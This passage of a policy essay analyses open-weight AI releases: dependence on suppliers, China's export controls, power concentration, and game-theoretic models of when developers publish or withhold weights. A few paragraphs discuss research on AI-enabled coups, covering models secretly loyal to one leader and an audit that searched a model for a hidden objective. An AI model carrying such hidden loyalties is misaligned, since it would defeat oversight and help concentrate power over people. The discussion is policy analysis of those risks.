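A more realistic protection is to keep a different, open model ready. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts its performance within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Lawfare treats GLM-5.2, Rio's model and a model from the Japanese laboratory Sakana as responses to the order. Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". For GLM-5.2, this explanation is only partly believable, because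 it was already early on 13 June in Beijing when the order reached Anthropic, so Z.ai must have finished training the model beforehand. Z.ai could still have adjusted the marketing, or perhaps the release date, in response.

Most customers had an easier alternative. The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. Customers could also still use models from OpenAI and Google.

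Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets a value of 1 a day from Fable, 0.85 from Opus and 0.8 from an open model on its own machines. Over 19 days without Fable, it loses 19 × 0.15 = 2.85 if it falls back on Opus and 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 if it falls back on the open model, so the open model would have been no use to it in June. If an order instead cuts the company off from every American hosted model for 19 days and it has no other provider, it loses 19 without an open model and 3.8 with one, a difference of 15.2. If keeping the open model ready costs 1 a year, this is worth doing when the yearly chance of such an order is above 1/15.2, or about 7%.

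A ministry in a country quarrelling with Washington can't ignore that risk, though a dentist in Toronto reasonably can. The ministry has to prepare before the order comes, and it needs hardware that the US government can't switch off. For a model as large as Kimi K3, that means a serious investment in chips. Renting them from an American cloud company would leave the ministry exposed to a slightly broader order.

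### Dependence on a few suppliers

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of hosted models in their working software. The article's author works for Reflection, a company that develops open models, and so has an interest in emphasizing this concentration.

Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, gives a different picture. The think tank ORF Middle East reports that models of Chinese origin went from under 2% of weekly tokens there in October 2024 to over 45% by April 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are people who have gone looking for a choice of models, and large companies with annual contracts behave differently. Counting tokens also gives extra weight to cheap models that people use heavily. And a model's developer isn't always the company that runs it. In April, Alibaba arranged for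 the American company Fireworks AI to host Qwen 3.6 Plus on Western infrastructure.

For governments, dependence on foreign suppliers is a question of sovereignty, meaning the ability to use AI on terms that another state can't dictate. The Brookings Institution cites the June suspension as evidence that middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier laboratory, face a real risk from the superpowers. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers such countries significantly better off relying on foreign open models than on foreign proprietary ones, though they would still be dependent. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report defends the choice of Gemma by arguing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

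Lawfare has also published a gloomier view, comparing Chinese open models to the subsidized telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. On this view, free weights encourage adoption, and the dependence comes from the costly chips, cloud services and software needed to use them.

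The comparison fits the chips and cloud services better than the weights. A country can replace a model more easily than a telephone network, provided its software doesn't rely on the first model's quirks. Replacing the chips and cloud services is harder. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers combine open models with varied hardware to avoid relying on either superpower. This would work only if they agreed on standards and pooled their purchasing.

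### Whether open releases will continue

A third stack would also need someone to keep publishing good models, and at present most of those publishers are Chinese companies. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China supports open weights because they help to offset its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Leading Chinese AI founders say the shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. If China overcomes the shortage, one of its main reasons for publishing will weaken.

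Beijing has already begun to reconsider open release. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's (2026) account of the report. By August, Cheung and Wang saw officials converging on a tiered system, in which companies would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

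On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. CNAS, a Washington think tank, introduced its October paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by calling the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models.

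Chinese open-weight releases have continued so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation on the draft. But the exemptions should worry a country hoping for independence. China would let foreigners keep the weights they have and continue renting its newest models, while reserving the power to decide which new weights they may have. A government can withdraw access to rented models. A ministry that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 can use it forever, but by 2030 the model would be four years old.

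### Market share and power

Power concentration here means that a small group gains control over other people, who cannot resist or reverse it. It differs from a large market share. Three companies with 88% of business customers may charge too much, but the customers can still switch, sue them or ask a legislature to break them up. A state with no market share may have overwhelming power over its citizens if it builds a model for its secret police.

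The June suspension falls somewhere between the two. Without giving detailed reasons, one government department removed a product that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people. It lifted the controls within three weeks, after working with Anthropic, which promised closer cooperation. The suspension is strong evidence of dependence but weak evidence of power concentration, because it was brief and customers could turn to other models. It does show that a government can take control of a closed model from a company in an afternoon.

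The argument that openness protects against power concentration goes as follows.

1. Advanced AI could let a company, a political leader or a government dominate everyone else.
2. Other people could resist if they had comparable models of their own.
3. Open weights give them such models, whether or not the powerful would like them to.
4. Openness therefore lowers the risk that anyone gains lasting control.

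Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give a well-known version of the first premise in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that outsiders can't detect, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone take over.

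Nobody has carried out such a coup, so this premise rests on reasoning about future systems. The risk matters even if a coup is unlikely, because the harm would be enormous and, by definition, hard to undo. The argument is weaker on how openness would counter each danger.

Open weights most directly address the danger of exclusive access, since anyone can use a published model. They also help with secret loyalties, because outsiders can examine the model. In the auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, the three teams that found the hidden objective had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. But open weights don't help against a leader who builds an army of loyal machines, because citizens with good models on their laptops can't replace soldiers who would have refused to fire.

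Open weights may even make that danger worse. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Department of Defense responded earlier in 2026 by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". Such a refusal would not stop a government that holds the weights of an equally good open model. American agencies are already acquiring this independence. The Atlantic Council reports that Palantir and Nvidia have announced a system for running Nvidia's open Nemotron models in which the agencies own the resulting weights.

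Supporters of openness can fairly reply that a society shouldn't depend on the consciences of a few chief executives. An executive may give in next time, or may be the person trying to take control. But the executive's refusal still protects people while it lasts, and publishing the weights gives up that protection.

### The same weights with different amounts of computing power

Even if everyone has the same model, those with more computing power can run more copies of it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) recognized the importance of this when it examined what would happen if AI developers shared their code and science. It argued that openness makes it less likely that one group will monopolize advanced AI through a breakthrough nobody else has, but does nothing about a group that owns most of the world's computing power. Bostrom thought a small group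 was more likely to gain a decisive lead through better algorithms than through more computing power, which favours openness. That judgement seems less reliable now that frontier models need so many chips.

A calculation shows when publication helps the weaker side. Let each side's strength be the quality of its model multiplied by its number of chips. A ruler has 100 chips and the opposition has 1. The best model available to everybody has a quality of 1, and a new model has a quality of 10.

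| | Ruler and opposition before publication | Ruler and opposition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler already has the new model | 1,000 and 1 | 1,000 and 10 |
| The ruler doesn't have it | 100 and 1 | 1,000 and 10 |

Suppose a ruler has a strength of 100, the opposition has a strength of 1, and a new model multiplies the strength of anyone who has it by ten. If the ruler already has the model, publishing it cuts the ruler's advantage from 1,000 to 1 to 100 to 1. If the ruler lacks it, publication leaves the ratio at 100 to 1 but widens the gap in strength from 99 to 990. Publication is clearly good for the opposition only in the first case.

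In the second case, the outcome depends on what each side is trying to do. Suppose that reading all of a country's private messages takes a strength of 500 and that keeping a small organization's plans secret takes 5. Neither side can do what it wants before publication, but both can afterwards. The activists are better off if their precautions defeat the new surveillance and worse off if they don't. Everyone else in the country is now under surveillance and has taken no precautions.

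Activists can run an open model themselves, which protects them in ways a hosted model can't. A dissident who uses a foreign company's chatbot to translate leaked documents leaves a record with that company, and the company may block the country, close the account or comply with a court order. A model run on a laptop keeps records only on that laptop. For translating, checking documents and organizing, a small model a year behind the frontier may be good enough. This benefit to freedom doesn't depend on matching the state's strength, and small models without dangerous capabilities can provide most of it.

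### Authoritarian states as users

Rulers can already benefit from published weights. The Diplomat (2024) reports that Chinese military users adapted a Meta model. Meta said this broke its terms of use, but the company had no way to enforce them against the People's Liberation Army.

That argument was stronger when the leading open models were American. China's government can use Kimi K3 whether or not Moonshot publishes it, since Moonshot is within its reach. This is the case in the calculation above where the ruler already has the model. Publication therefore adds little to Beijing's power over its own citizens, while giving people elsewhere a model they wouldn't otherwise control.

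Authoritarian governments without a leading laboratory have more to gain from open weights. A state with plenty of money and chips but few AI researchers can download Kimi K3 and use it to read its citizens' messages. If it had to rent a hosted model instead, the provider could notice and refuse, or at least someone would have to decide to help. The same release can therefore harm freedom in a smaller dictatorship even if it does no such harm in China.

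In its July statement, Anthropic ranked the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States in AI above the danger of misuse by individuals, and said that whether those governments' models are open is irrelevant to the first danger. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. Neither publishing other models nor banning them will stop a state that can do this.

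This objection is correct as far as it goes. Openness can't prevent a secret model, though it might help the people on the receiving end to defend themselves. Anthropic's own remedy is chip controls and action against distillation. If it works, it will reduce the risk of domination from Beijing. It will also leave the ability to train frontier models with a handful of American companies and the government that can give them orders, so a country that fears both superpowers has reason to want open models as well. (What power the enforcers of such measures acquire is a separate problem.)

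### How late a check can arrive

The third premise, that open weights give people *comparable* models, depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Estimates range from about two months to ten, but they mostly leave out unreleased models, which a company planning a takeover would use.

A lag in months doesn't translate directly into a difference in strength. If capability doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind faces one that is 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a lag of six months:

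| Time for capability to double | Advantage of the leading model |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

At the slower rates, people with open models are at a disadvantage but can still compete. If AI systems speed up AI research enough for capability to double every month, the same six-month lag becomes enormous. Openness would then be a weak check when the danger of someone racing ahead was greatest. Nobody knows how to convert benchmark scores into power over other people, so the table shows only how sensitive the argument is to the speed of progress.

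There are two good replies. The first is that taking control of a country requires much more than the best model. It requires control of the police, courts, banks and television stations, and if that takes two years, defenders will have had time to respond with several generations of open models. The second is that defenders don't always need a model as good as the attacker's. For example, a bank needs to fix the software flaws that the attacker's model can find, and a model somewhat behind the frontier may find most of them.

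Both replies assume that developers will keep releasing open models. Someone seizing power would want to stop new releases early, and it is easier to stop a few companies from publishing models than to confiscate every copy of those already published. The existing models would therefore remain a check on power, but a steadily weaker one.

### Three closed providers and one open model

Much of the protection that people attribute to open weights could come from having several closed developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans against Western governments merging their leading AI efforts into one, mainly because this would concentrate power. Even without publishing their weights, separate projects can watch each other, compete to offer access and refuse to take part in one another's schemes.

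Comparing two worlds isolates what openness adds. The first has three equally capable closed providers in the same country. The second has the same three providers and an open model that is always six months behind them.

| What happens | With three closed providers | With the open model as well |
|---|---|---|
| One provider cuts off a customer | The customer moves to another | Little changes |
| The government orders all three to cut off a foreign country | The country has no capable model | It keeps one that is six months behind |
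| All three forbid the same lawful use | Nobody can do it | People with a copy can |
| One company's leaders use a secret model to seize power | Two strong rivals can resist | Many weaker defenders can join them |
| The government takes over all three companies | No independent group has a capable model | Independent groups have one, but it ages |
| A foreign ruler with many chips wants help with surveillance | All three can refuse | The ruler downloads the open model |

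The open model helps most when a single event affects all three providers. Suppose that in any year each provider has an independent 10% chance of cutting off a particular foreign customer, and that there is also a 2% chance of a government order requiring all three to do so. The chance that all three cut off the customer without an order is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Adding the chance of an order brings the total to about 2.1%.

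A fourth closed provider in the same country would reduce this risk only to 2.0%, because the order would cover it too. A fourth provider in another country, out of reach of the order and with its own 10% chance of refusing, would reduce it to 0.2%. An open model on the customer's own hardware would reduce it almost to zero, but the customer would be using an older model. Most of the protection against being cut off therefore comes from having a supplier under a different government, which can be a hosted service. Open weights add protection in case both governments turn against the customer, independently or by agreement.

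If one company tries to seize power, its two rivals matter more than the open model, because they have equally good models and far more chips than most of the public. The open model becomes important if the rivals join in or the government controls all three companies. How long it stays useful then depends on which country its developer is in. If the developer is in the same country as the companies, the government can stop the next release, and a model that was six months behind will be eighteen months behind a year later. A developer in another country could keep publishing if its own government still allowed it.

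## How the benefits change the case for restraint

In the wall example, safety was the only thing the group could gain, and more restraint never reduced it. Published weights also help researchers, network defenders and people who don't want to depend on one supplier. A small game with invented numbers shows how these benefits affect what developers will do and what would be best for everyone else.

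### A release game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B could each publish a model at a new level of capability. A developer that publishes gains p for itself, for instance from reputation or other people's improvements to the model. If either publishes, each developer and each bystander suffers a harm h and receives a benefit b. A second release changes neither h nor b, because anyone who wanted such a model already has one.

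Let p = 2 and h = 6. With no public benefit (b = 0), the game is a small version of the shared-risk argument. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −6, −4 |
| **A releases** | −4, −6 | −4, −4 |

If B withholds, A does better by withholding too (0 instead of −4). If B releases, the harm happens anyway, so A does better by releasing and gaining the benefit of 2 (−4 instead of −6). It is therefore stable for both to withhold or for both to release, although both developers prefer that neither releases. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they stay together, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare.

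A prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve, because each side does better by releasing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had released. The release game becomes one if being the only publisher is worth much more than being one of two. Suppose a sole publisher gains 7, while two publishers gain 2 each. Publishing alone then leaves A with a net 1, which beats 0, so A publishes even if it is certain that B won't. The same is true for B, so both publish and get −4. Keeping p at 2 in every case therefore favours the case for restraint.

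### How much trust restraint needs

In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B. Let q be the chance that B holds back. If A releases, it gets p + b − h for certain. If A withholds, it gets b − h with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise. Withholding is better when

(1 − q)(b − h) > p + b − h,

which simplifies to q > p/(h − b) as long as the harm exceeds the benefit. A's decision matters to the public only if B would have held back, so A is comparing a certain gain of p with a chance q of causing a net loss of h − b.

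With no public benefit (b = 0), A needs to be more than 1/3 confident that B will withhold before it withholds too. If b is 3, mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both developers and for every bystander, but A needs to be more than 2/3 confident. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to withhold or release would withhold when b is below 2 and release when b is above 2. When b is between 2 and 4, two such developers would both release, even though both would do better if both withheld.

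Extra rivals make this worse, because A's restraint is wasted unless all of them hold back. If each of five rivals independently has a probability q of holding back, the chance that all five do is q⁵. For that chance to exceed 1/3, A must believe each rival is more than about 80% likely to hold back. For it to exceed 2/3, the figure is about 92%. If the rivals tend to act together, A needs less confidence in each one.

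Trust also has to last. A rival that is 98% likely to hold back in any given month has a 62% chance of holding back for two years. That is enough when b is 0 but not when b is 3.

Experiments offer some hope that people can settle on the better outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested whether free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but players who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the ideal. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, are less hopeful, noting that experiments have not supported the idea that players will select an equilibrium because it is best for everyone.

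Varian's remedy was to let one party move first where the other can see it. Releasing weights is a visible and final move, but withholding them is neither visible nor final, since the developer can still publish them later.

### What happens as the benefits grow

Larger benefits change the kind of problem the developers face. The table also includes a case in which publishing leaves the developer worse off (p = −2), as it might for a company that sells hosted access. In every row, h is 6.

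| p | b | What the developers do | Each developer's payoff | Each bystander's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Both withhold or both release | 0 or −4 | 0 or −6 |
| 2 | 3 | Both withhold or both release | 0 or −1 | 0 or −3 |
| 2 | 5 | Both release | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | Both release | 3 | 1 |
| −2 | 7 | Both withhold | 0 | 0 |

When b is 5, trust between the developers can't produce restraint, because A would publish even if it were certain that B wouldn't. Both developers gain 1 when both publish, so they have no reason to promise each other restraint. Every bystander loses 1, and there may be millions of them. Developers who met to discuss voluntary limits could sincerely agree that none were needed, so any pressure to hold back would have to come from outside their group.

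When b is 7, everyone gains from a release. Holding back would cost each developer 3 and each bystander 1.

In the last row, a lone publisher would end up with −1 and everyone else with 1. Neither developer publishes, although one release would benefit everyone except the company that made it. Economists expect public goods to be undersupplied in this way, and the remedy is to reward publishing, not penalize it.

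If b rises to 9, publishing becomes worthwhile even for a developer that loses 2 by doing so, since it still ends up with 1. But it would get 3 if its rival published instead, so each developer has a reason to wait for the other. This is a best-shot problem, because only one release is needed. Harrison and Hirshleifer expected and found the most free riding in problems of this kind.

### When developers disagree about the balance

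So far both developers have known b and h. Suppose instead that A believes b is 3 and B believes it is 7. B publishes regardless of what A does. A still thinks the release is harmful, but it now expects a payoff of −1 from publishing and −3 from withholding, so it publishes too. If A is right about b, every bystander loses 3.

B would have published regardless of A even with a less optimistic estimate of b, as long as it was above 4. That includes values at which B would admit that the public loses. Mutual restraint requires both developers to believe that b is below 4, and each to be confident enough that the other believes it too.

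People disagree about whether b exceeds h. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted there, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue could be right about some releases and Papadatos about others. Landolt and colleagues found that the balance also depends on who gets the model first.

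### Why followers publish and leaders don't

The private gain p differs between companies. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Open Source?*, which models the AI race. They assume that each team cares about its position relative to its best rival. A team that opens its model moves forward because outsiders contribute fixes, improvements and good publicity. Its rivals also move forward, because they can study the model and build on it. A team gains from opening only if it moves forward more than its best rival does.

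Suppose the leader is at 10 and a follower is at 6. Outsiders' contributions are worth 2.5 to either team. The leader gains 0.5 by learning from the follower's model, while the follower gains 4.5 by learning from the leader's.

| Who opens | Leader's position | Follower's position | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The follower | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| The leader | 12.5 | 10.5 | 2 |
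| Both | 13 | 13 | 0 |

When either the leader or the follower opens, the leader's advantage shrinks by 2, whatever the other does. If a unit of position is worth a unit of payoff, p is 2 for the follower and −2 for the leader.

These values change the trust problem. When b is 0, the leader keeps its weights private out of self-interest, and a lone follower can count on that. The follower also withholds, because publishing would give it −4. The problem arises with a second follower, because each follower then has to trust the other not to publish. A promise by the leading closed laboratories not to publish would therefore require little sacrifice from them and would not reassure Moonshot that Z.ai will withhold.

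Mladenovic and colleagues leave harm out of their model. They measure social welfare as total scientific progress, and in this example the total rises whenever either team opens. The leader's release alone would add 7, so on that measure the leader ought to publish. That conclusion would hold only if the release did no serious harm. The model therefore helps to predict who will publish, but judging whether they should also requires accounting for harm.

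The model also assumes that the winner takes all, so a follower will help other followers as long as none of them overtakes the leader. In reality, followers compete with each other for customers. Mladenovic and colleagues also warn that the predictions are highly sensitive to the numbers, because one team's release can change which rival is ahead.

### What companies gain in practice

Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) provides some evidence for the pattern. It finds that the further a model surpassed the best open model of the time in quality, the less likely its owner was to open it, other things being equal.

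Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to study how openness affects the number of developers who adopt a model. For a model of median quality (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), greater openness went with more adoption. The estimated effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative above about 0.43. The best model in the data scored 0.575. One explanation they offer is that few people can run the best models on their own machines, so openness is worth less for those models.

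Jamison and Yu also estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the company. In their account, the rest of the motive is long-term, because other developers build on the model and the company uses what it learns from them to improve the next one. Of the four main companies they examined, only Alibaba had a clear short-term gain, from its Qwen models. But their method infers costs and future gains from the companies' choices by assuming those choices were profitable, so it can't show that openness is profitable.

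Other figures suggest that developers of open models keep little of the value they create. According to a Mozilla report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. Some of this gap is due to the lower price users pay. The gap is consistent with a large b and a small p, the combination most likely to leave a beneficial model unpublished.

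A company whose reward lies mostly in the future can easily change its mind about openness. RedMonk, an analyst firm, counted 96 models in September 2026, found that 51% were open in some form, and noted how often companies switch. OpenAI opened GPT-2 in 2019, closed GPT-3 in 2020 and published gpt-oss in 2025. Meta, which had published the Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and promised to open it later, but had not done so by September. Also in April, DIGITIMES reported that Alibaba was restricting its latest models while planning to release smaller open ones. By the autumn, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 was among the leading open models.

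This instability affects both sides of the argument. Closed companies that now withhold their weights out of self-interest may release them if they fall behind, and the trailing companies that supply the public with open models may stop if they catch up.

### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

The game treats the model as the first of its kind, so b and h are the whole benefit and the whole harm. Real releases enter a world that already has open models, closed models and search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure of harm is therefore marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do without it. They set out six steps for assessing it:

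1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone and ignore any safeguards. A model therefore needn't be near the frontier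 to add harm.

A finding of low marginal risk applies only to a particular model at a particular date. The judgement about security flaws was reasonable in February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. By November 2026, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was naming cheap, capable open models as one cause of a rise in attacks.

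Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, and that they don't consider what the public loses when a developer withholds a model. Benefits should be counted the same way as harms, so a release shouldn't get credit for what researchers could already do with older and safer open models, just as it shouldn't be blamed for what criminals could already do without it.

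Suppose a new model has a total benefit of 7 and a total harm of 6, and older open models already produce part of each.

| | Total | Already available | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Harm | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The release leaves everyone better off by 1 in total but worse off by 3 at the margin. With p still at 2, the developers are back in the stag hunt, and each needs to be more than 2/(5 − 2) = 2/3 confident that the other will hold back.

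The marginal benefits and harms can also favour release. Moonshot cut K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing it. If a model like that adds a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, everyone gains 2 from it, even if the totals look alarming.

Older models probably often supply more of the benefit than of the harm, as with much safety research. Network defence is the main exception.

The comparison should also include closed models. If a company could get the same help from a hosted model at a similar price, the release adds only what having the weights allows, such as privacy, the ability to modify the model, and access that a provider can't cut off. Likewise, an attacker who can already bypass a provider's safeguards gains less from a release.

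Developers have begun to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit, though they measure the two unequally. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, recommends weighing both, but its techniques for marginal analysis cover only the risk. It also calls for the most intensive testing when a release surpasses the best closed models, and for lighter measures when a release is well below them. Comparison with closed models is a doubtful measure of added risk, because a model can trail the best of them and still be far more capable than anything an attacker could previously download.

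The risks are uncertain too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. Any estimate of b − h is therefore a difference between two poorly measured quantities, and it may have the wrong sign when they are close.

### After a rival has published

Once a rival has published comparable weights, another release adds less benefit and less harm, so the developer's own gain, p, determines whether it publishes. Suppose the next release would add a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0.5, for a net harm of 0.2. For a developer with a p of 2, the trust threshold is 2/0.2 = 10. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, every such developer publishes.

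A release can add very little to a risk that is already high. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add beyond what existing technology already allows, according to its study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). On one biological test, gpt-oss scored only slightly higher than rivals' open models, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models on that test, open and closed, came within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance.

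The post *marginal risk is bs* objects to this whole approach. If every developer counts only the risk it adds to what the others have done, each can call its own contribution small while the total becomes unacceptable. A developer can also make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. In the example above, everyone loses 0.2 from each release, which seems too little to dispute, but after 20 such releases everyone has lost 4.

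A reader of the post illustrated the same problem with three developers racing to build a superintelligent AI. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, and a success is 90% likely to end in disaster. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points, even though it is doing the same thing as the first. The example is about building AI rather than publishing weights, but the arithmetic applies to any harm that one party can cause alone.

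Companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, considered competitors' models when judging risk. OpenAI's policy would let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

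According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model leaves misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents, by contrast, increase with the number of people using a risky model, whichever company made it.

These conditions can change the result of the release game, which assumed that a second release adds no harm. Suppose instead that it adds 3, half as much as the first, and that b is 0. If B has published, A gets −6 by withholding and 2 − 9 = −7 by publishing. A should now withhold whatever B does, so it doesn't need to trust B. A developer can therefore use a rival's release as an excuse to publish only when the extra harm to itself is smaller than its gain. Even then, the excuse gives the developer a reason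 to publish but doesn't show that the public is better off.

Measuring risk from a fixed starting point can keep small increases from adding up unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers don't consistently say which they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a drawback in each. A baseline that moves as riskier models are released allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", while a fixed one could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on regardless.

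A developer deciding about one release needs the moving baseline, which shows what that release would change. A government deciding whether the whole series of releases is acceptable needs the fixed baseline, and should count the accumulated benefits as well as the harms. If each of the 20 releases added a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0.5, the public has gained 6 and lost 10. A report that listed only the total harm of 10 would be as misleading as one that listed only the 0.5 from the last release.

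### Which benefits need many releases

The value of another release also depends on how the benefits combine. Many of them roughly follow the best-shot rule, because people need one good open model and gain little from a second that does the same job. Hugging Face needed one capable model to investigate the intrusion it suffered. A hospital that wants to keep its records private needs one model that it can run itself. Even competition between hosts can come from a single release, as when seven companies offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights appeared.

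Under this rule, the public loses little when one developer holds back, as long as another publishes something comparable. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, the open ecosystem absorbed the loss and stayed stable, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Releases also come close together. Tunguz lists three announcements of large open models within five days in July 2026: Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines, Kimi K3, and a preview of Qwen 3.8. If any one of them had not appeared, most users would have had a near substitute.

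The same rule applies to misuse. The first release at a new level of capability brings most of the harm and most of the best-shot benefits, so the balance of b and h matters most for that release.

Other benefits grow with the number of independent releases:

- **Research that generalizes:** one model is enough for many experiments, but a result that holds across several developers' models is more convincing than a result from one.
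- **Security of supply:** a country that relies on open models is safer if several developers publish them, particularly under different governments.
- **Resilience:** when many organizations build on the same model, they share its flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues compare the last problem to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that caused widespread trouble because so many computers used processors from the same few makers. If 100 hospitals rely on one open model with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are vulnerable at once. If the hospitals divide equally among four independent models with the same chance of a flaw, the expected number of vulnerable hospitals is still 10. But the chance that all of them are vulnerable falls to 0.01%, while the chance that at least 25 are rises to 34%. Variety makes smaller failures more likely and total failure much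 less likely, which is usually worthwhile because the unaffected hospitals can take the others' patients.

This works only if the releases are independent. By April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, according to DIGITIMES. A flaw in a Qwen base model could be present in all the models built on it. Distillation may have a similar effect if several developers train on the same closed model's answers.

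The value of restraint therefore differs between the first developer to reach a dangerous capability and those that follow. Before anyone has published a model with that capability, withholding it can prevent nearly all of the harm, and several safer models can instead provide the benefits that depend on having many open models. Once a comparable model is public, releasing another helps attackers little if the conditions that Williams and colleagues describe are met, and it may still add some variety and security of supply. How much it adds depends on where it comes from. A release from a fifth Chinese developer would do little for a country worried about an export order from Beijing, while a first comparable release from Europe would help considerably more.

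## Uncertainty, disagreement and releases that cannot be undone

Even developers who care only about the public can disagree about whether a release would do more good than harm. Özcan and colleagues point out that the decision rests solely on each developer's judgement, and *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for making it. Because one developer's release is enough to make a capability public, the outcome for everyone depends on the judgement of the most optimistic developer.

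### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this problem its name and a simple model. Each of N agents can take an action that affects everybody, and does so if it judges the action to be good overall. An agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is independent of the other agents' errors and as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of judging it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

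1 − (1 − p)^N.

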